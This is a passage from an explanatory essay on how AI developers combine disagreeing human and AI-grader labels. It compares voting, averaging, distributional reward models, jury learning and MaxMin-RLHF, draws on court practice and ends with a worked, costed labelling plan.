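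For judgments about a shared question, neither method is always better. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) recommend that a court facing the paradox hold a "metavote" on which method to use. The judges would first discuss, among other things, whether the result or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are.

When several graders apply a rubric, the best way to combine their labels depends on whether they disagree because of slips or because they have different standards. Suppose an answer meets all ten criteria of a rubric, but each of three graders has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing it on each criterion. A single grader will pass the answer on all ten criteria only 35% of the time. A majority vote on each criterion raises that to about 75%, while a majority vote on the overall verdicts lowers it to 28%.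 Voting on each criterion works better here because it removes slips before they can add up. But if each grader has a considered objection under a different criterion, the same method would pass an answer that every grader thinks is unacceptable.

Like the principles Buyl and colleagues studied, a rubric's criteria can favour different answers, and the rubric may not rank them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that an AI grader can agree with a person about the winner even though the rubric supports either choice. A unanimous vote would then reflect a priority that the graders happen to share, and better reasoning can't supply a trade-off rule that the rubric leaves out. In the paper's test, a grader may name a winner only if no criterion favours the other answer, and has to defer if the criteria conflict.

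### Does the choice of method change what people see?

The study of Malaysian users by Chua and colleagues examined what is lost when a project keeps only the winning answer, but didn't train any models. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three raters accepted the answer that gave practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations. A project that kept only the winner would lose the second answer, and one that turned the votes into preference data would record it as "rejected".

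| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which it is the single winner | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Prompts on which a majority accepted it | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Total acceptances | 212 | 220 | 193 |

A looks far ahead of C when only winners are counted, but C had a majority on nearly as many prompts as A, and B had the most acceptances. Chua and colleagues see this as a distortion caused by picking one winner, but tie-breaking may explain much of it. At least two answers tied for first on 44 of the 107 prompts, yet the table gives every prompt a winner. If the software gave ties to whichever answer was listed first, as many programs do by default, A would gain and C would lose. That would still be an effect of the aggregation method, but a much easier one to fix.

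In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot answers on gender-related topics for toxicity and four other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers on a five-point scale, and their scores differed about 85% of the time.

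Ali and colleagues then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven small and medium-sized models on each version. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

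Ali and colleagues found that training a model on every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than training it on the majority rating. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority votes suppress it.

The five versions contained different amounts of data, however. There were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings, but raters fully agreed on only about 260 answers, so the weak result in the last row may come from a lack of examples. Comparing the average rating with the first rater's rating is fairer, since both give one label per answer. The average did much better, as expected if averaging removes slips, and almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority votes on a five-point scale, where three raters may not produce a majority, than against averaging.

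Lower toxicity is also only one possible goal, and it doesn't show that a model represents its raters fairly. Men in the study tended to rate the same answers as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. That is about half the difference between using the average rating and using the majority, so in this experiment the method of combining ratings affected toxicity more than whether the ratings came from men or women. Both groups also disagreed a great deal among themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity of 0.38 in each, so neither had a common view for a model to represent.

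### Some rule is unavoidable

A chatbot asked how to discipline a pet has to choose between refusing, listing some methods and writing something in between, and each choice will disappoint some raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that any system that ranks answers on a single scale has to combine people's views somehow. Copying a randomly chosen rater or leaving the decision to the company's staff would also be rules for settling the disagreement.

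This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all aggregation, but it doesn't justify any particular rule or excuse a developer for using one without noticing. Judges who face the doctrinal paradox can discuss it and vote on how to proceed, but raters who work alone and never see one another's labels can't, so the developer has to choose for them.

The choice depends partly on why the raters' views should count, a question Kornhauser and Sager ask about judges. More judges make sense if each is trying to find the right answer, but it is hard to see why the personal tastes of nine judges should settle anything for a whole society, or why nine would be better than three. The tastes of 40 contractors have no special authority over a chatbot's users either. They matter if the contractors represent the users, as the audience at a film's test screening represents the wider public. In that case,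 extra raters help only if they resemble the users whose views are missing. For the admissions chatbot, adding a thousand more high-income students would only strengthen the misleading evidence in the reward model's training data that nobody wants to hear about Pell Grants.

Moral disagreements don't quite fit this scheme. A rater who thinks it wrong to hit a dog believes that a rater who approves of it is mistaken, whereas someone who prefers fish doesn't think that someone who prefers meat is mistaken. In Kornhauser and Sager's terms, both raters are making judgments. A vote can settle what the chatbot will say to dog owners, but by Condorcet's theorem it is evidence of who is right only if raters tend to get such questions right, and the two sides would probably disagree about whether they do.

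## What can be done with labels on which people still disagree?

If three out of five raters would let a chatbot suggest ways to discipline a pet, a developer can train a model on the three-to-two split instead of reducing the votes to one label. Some methods for doing this need only the raters' choices, while others also need a record of who made each choice.

### Predicting the split

Most AI graders name a winner. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained graders to state a probability instead: the share of people who would prefer answer B. When a pair has ten labels, the grader can learn to copy the recorded share. When it has only one, there is no share to copy, so Li and colleagues trained the grader with a reward. If the grader states probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 when the rater chose B and 0 otherwise, the reward is

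$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer B. A grader that always gives B a 100% chance of being preferred scores 1 when the rater prefers B and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.70. A grader that gives B a 70% chance scores 0.91 or 0.51, for an average of 0.79, which is the highest possible average. Over many similar pairs, the grader can therefore learn the split even if each pair has only one label.

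Li and colleagues used 50,000 labels in two ways. The table shows the results for one small model, Gemma-2-9B, with typical errors calculated from the published squared errors.

| Method | Typical error in the predicted share | Matches the majority |
|---|---|---|
| No training, reasons before answering | 33 points | 79% |
| One correction applied to all its probabilities | 29 points | 81% |
| Trained on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each | 31 points | 83% |
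| Trained on 50,000 pairs with one label each | 28 points | 87% |

Spreading the labels over more pairs worked better, but the training method also changed, so the extra pairs may not explain all of the improvement. An error of 28 points is still large, since it could turn an even split into 78 to 22. Some of that error comes from chance, because each share used for testing was based on ten labels.

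A bigger limitation is that the labels came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a randomly chosen persona each time, so the graders learned from disagreements between simulated people. Li and colleagues did test the graders on 1,000 examples that three human experts had labelled. The last grader in the table matched the experts' majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, but this test didn't measure how well it could predict the split among the experts.

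Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, used real people's ratings from 14 benchmarks. They left the grader unchanged and trained a small add-on that adjusts its internal calculations at one layer. The average distance between the grader's and people's rating distributions fell from 0.565 to 0.352, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and about 0.83 means no overlap. Simpler methods that only adjusted the grader's final probabilities achieved most of that gain, with the best reaching 0.377. Fine-tuning the grader matched people somewhat better than the add-on, but required training about 88 times as many parameters.

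Training may not completely close the gap between AI graders and people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared them on two Indian benchmarks. Training made the graders use more of the rating scale but hardly changed the pattern of their scores, and a gap remained after every kind of training tested.

### A range of scores for each answer

Reward models can also represent disagreement. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a partial remedy for the Borda-count problem they had identified. It uses ordinary preference data, with no record of who chose what, but the reward model gives each answer a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

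$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, and answers that raters treat inconsistently tend to get a wide spread.

The spreads can reveal a problem in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated that differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness choices and 77% for the harmlessness choices, but 53% when they combined the two. A developer who didn't know that raters had followed two different instructions would have had reason to investigate the drop, though the figure wouldn't show whether instructions, values or carelessness had caused it.

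A developer can also use the spread to be cautious, by ranking answers on a score near the bottom of their range instead of the mean. One version of the model then preferred the harmful answer on 13% of prompts designed to trick chatbots, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. The improvement came from the caution, because the same model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time when it used the mean. The cautious version matched raters on helpfulness 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. But ranking by the worst plausible score gives whoever dislikes an answer most something close to a veto, which makes much more sense for questions about bomb-making than for questions about politics.

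*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method, which trains several reward models and gives each a weight. The total weight of the models that prefer one answer over another should equal the share of raters who do. In the earlier example, 60% of raters ranked three answers A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A, and a single reward model put B first. Two reward models, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would reproduce every split exactly. Real data is messier, so Halpern and colleagues add models one at a time and train each on the splits that the earlier ones got wrong. Their small sets of models matched raters' splits better than any single reward model could.

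Neither method shows whether the same people take the same side on different questions. If half of raters like blunt medical advice and half like formal emails, the splits look the same whether or not these are the same people. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) makes this criticism of distributional preference learning, and Halpern and colleagues accept that their reward models needn't correspond to any real group.

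A developer with several reward models, and a chatbot trained on each, has to decide which answer to show. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several answers or a combined one, letting users choose a model, or picking a model at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Random choice would add variety to stories but would be odd for safety questions, because someone who asked the same dangerous question twice might be refused the first time and answered the second.

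### Choosing a jury

If a project knows who gave each label, it can decide openly whose opinions count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents an early way to do this for toxic comments. It uses 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people, along with each rater's gender, race, politics and other characteristics. Its model predicts how every rater would score a new comment.

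The developer then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six men and six women. The software draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each one, and takes the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

| Model | Typical error for one rater's score |
|---|---|
| Same prediction for everybody | 0.90 |
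| Uses raters' groups | 0.81 |
| Uses groups and individual raters | 0.61 |

Information about raters' groups accounted for less than a third of the improvement, which is good evidence against treating a group as having one opinion. Gordon and colleagues therefore model individuals, show where each juror stands within their group, and block groups with too few raters to fill the jury seats. The standard model was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. The full model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

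When content moderators designed their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. This shows that the jury's composition matters, but not that the new classifications were better. The method also requires personal information about raters, and it predicts the jurors' votes without any of them reading the comment.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed a fixed rule: make the chatbot as good as possible for the group that likes it least. The project records which rater made each choice but doesn't need to know their groups. The software starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats. It then trains the chatbot to maximise

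$$\min_{u}\; \text{average score from } r_u$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$, and the usual penalty keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version. At each step, training improves the answers for whichever group currently has the lowest score.

Chakraborty and colleagues first showed that a single reward model can predict a minority's choices poorly. When two groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is worse than a coin toss.

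MaxMin training did better. In one test, its answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's, compared with 56% and 52% for ordinary training on equal groups. However, GPT-4 simulated all the raters and judged the results, using only 50 prompts, and the groups were easy to find because the researchers had given them opposing instructions.

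Real minorities are often small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that in a simple test with film reviews, MaxMin served both groups about equally well only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. Each reward model learns only from its own group, so a small group gets an unreliable one. Their successor method learns the traits all groups have in common from everyone's choices, and uses each group's own choices only to learn how much weight that group gives each trait. It beat MaxMin by up to 20% in win rate. *APPA* (2026) instead changes how the groups are weighted. At each step, MaxMin gives weight only to the worst-off group, whereas APPA gives every group some weight and keeps adjusting the weights.

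### Whose view should govern?

Even if every view is kept in the data, someone still has to decide which one the chatbot should follow. In this invented example, three groups of users score three possible answers from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Group 1 (60% of users) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (10%) | Average over all users | Lowest group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 7 | 3 | 6.0 | 3 |
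| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

A majority vote chooses X, the average chooses Y, and MaxMin chooses Z. Copying a randomly chosen user gives X 60% of the time, Y 30% and Z 10%. Better data about the groups wouldn't show which of these rules is right.

MaxMin can make most users much worse off to give the worst-off group a small gain, even though it may seem the fairest rule. If all three groups gave Z only 3.1, MaxMin would still select Z over Y. Group 3 would gain 0.1 points, while the other 90% of users would lose about three or four points each. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups and makes their scores comparable.

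### What courts do instead

Appeals courts settle disagreements between judges by majority vote. An appeal usually goes to three judges, and a judge who disagrees with the majority can publish a dissent. If the court publishes its opinion as precedent, later panels have to follow it, even when the first panel chose between two reasonable readings. Some trial courts also used sentencing councils, in which judges discussed a case before the assigned judge chose the sentence.

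These methods take time that busy courts don't have. *Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) reports that the caseload of the US federal appeal courts grew about fifteenfold between 1960 and 2010, and that by 2017 almost 90% of their decisions were short, unpublished and not binding on later panels. It proposes using a statistical model of past decisions to find the cases that most need a second look. The model estimates what share of possible panels would reverse the lower court. If a panel reverses when only 10% of possible panels would, its decision has a 90% "degree of error". If about half would reverse, the case is unstable and the law probably needs clarifying.

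Copus trained such a model on 16,357 civil decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the appeal court for the western United States, and tested it on 1,890 later ones. Among published decisions with an estimated degree of error above 70%, 29% had a dissent, compared with about 17% of all published decisions. Decisions with higher estimates were also more likely to be criticized later or run into trouble on appeal. Dissents and criticism are rare in unpublished cases, so this test provides little evidence about the decisions that get the least attention.

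"Error" here means departure from what the court usually does. A panel that corrected a long-standing injustice would rank near the top of the list. Copus would therefore use the model only to direct judges' attention, never to decide a case, and recommends four reforms:

- Send unusual decisions to the court's other judges.
- Publish a list of unusual decisions that the court left unpublished.
- Normally publish an opinion when panels would split about evenly.
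- Give staff lawyers the cases on which nearly all panels would agree.

AI developers have tried some of the methods courts use. Panels are common, but Kohli found that shared errors limit their value when the members are AI models. In the study of sentence pairs, written reasons helped people withdraw mistaken labels but didn't resolve every disagreement.

Raters could use a collection of decided cases as precedent, looking up how the project had settled a similar case and why. Chen and Zhang's experiment came close to this, and the guidelines its groups wrote reduced disagreement. This is evidence that settled cases can make labels more consistent, but it doesn't show that the groups settled the cases well.

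Copus's method could also be adapted to labelling. If a grader predicts that 90% of people would pass an answer and a rater flags it, a second rater should check the label. If the grader predicts an even split, the project should examine its labelling rule. Comparing labels with predictions in this way would catch lenient labels as well as strict ones, whereas patent appeals for years failed to catch lenient decisions.

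### A labelling plan with numbers

Suppose a project has 10,000 chatbot answers and 20 raters, who score each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more flags the answer.

| Step | Answers | Labels for each | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign to one rater at random | 9,800 | 1 | 9,800 |
| Give a random shared set to every rater | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Repeat part of the shared set later | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
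| Relabel contested answers | 500 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Relabel a random sample of the other answers | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Total | 10,000 | – | 17,600 |

The raters work alone and don't know which answers are shared or repeated. The repeats come several weeks later, mixed in with new answers, so that raters are less likely to remember their first scores.

To find contested answers, the project can use a grader that predicts what share of people will flag each answer. The project picks answers with a predicted share of 30% to 70%, plus those where the rater's label contradicts a confident prediction. Because the second group was picked for having an unusual first label, the project should calculate the split for those answers from the four new labels alone. The random sample of other answers is meant to catch disputes that the grader misses, as AI graders often did with the "covert" requests for help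 with research misconduct.

The shared set and the repeats separate the sources of disagreement. In this invented result, the variance due to severity is 36, which is the variance of raters' average scores on the shared set after a small correction for chance. A further variance of 164 remains after accounting for severity and for differences between answers. When raters score the same answer twice, the average squared difference between the two scores is 128. Half of that, 64, is occasion noise, so personal patterns account for the other 100 of the 164.

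| Source | Variance | Standard deviation | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 36 | 6 points | 18% |
| Personal pattern | 100 | 10 points | 50% |
| Occasion noise | 64 | 8 points | 32% |

The project can correct for severity by adjusting each rater's scores, and reduce occasion noise by averaging. It should examine each rater's personal patterns before removing them, because they may reflect both misunderstandings and values. These figures are rough because there are only 20 raters. If severity follows a bell curve, its true standard deviation among similar people could plausibly be between 4.6 and 8.8 points.

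Finally, the project should report the splits that remain. Suppose that on 30 of the 200 shared answers, at least five raters flag the answer and at least five pass it. The project asks those raters for their reasons, supplies missing facts and clarifies its instructions. It finds that six splits came from slips or missing facts and 12 from unclear wording, while 12 remain. The project can report that about 6% of its answers divide raters for reasons it couldn't remove, with a plausible range of 3.5% to 10%. For these answers, it should keep all the labels and state which rule decides what the chatbot does.

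The four labels on a contested answer give only a rough idea of the split. If people divide 60 to 40, four raters will still all agree about 16% of the time. Even the majority can change with more labels. Lyu and colleagues cite a project that collected 100 labels for each sentence pair in two selected sets. The original majority label changed on 25% of one set and 32% of the other.

If raters compare answers instead of scoring them, the project should also ask them whether each answer is acceptable, since raters who prefer different answers may accept both. When Chua and colleagues asked this in Malaysia, 106 of the 107 prompts had at least one answer that a majority accepted.

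At a dollar a label, the plan costs $17,600 instead of $10,000, and the extra money could have bought labels for 7,600 more answers. If the project only wants to know how harmful its answers are on average, more answers are the better purchase. With $B$ labels in total and $m$ labels per answer, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{m\,\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{labels}}}{B}$$

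where $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ measures real differences between answers and $\sigma^2_{\text{labels}}$ measures disagreement about the same answer. The result is lowest when $m$ is 1, which is why the plan gives most answers a single label. But no number of single labels would have shown that half of the disagreement came from personal patterns.

The plan also provides little information about small groups. If 5% of users belong to a religious minority, a representative team of 20 would include one member, and the project couldn't distinguish that person's own habits from a view the group shares. For another $4,000, it could recruit 20 more raters from the minority and give them the same 200 shared answers. It would then have a fair idea of how those raters differ from the rest and how much they disagree among themselves.
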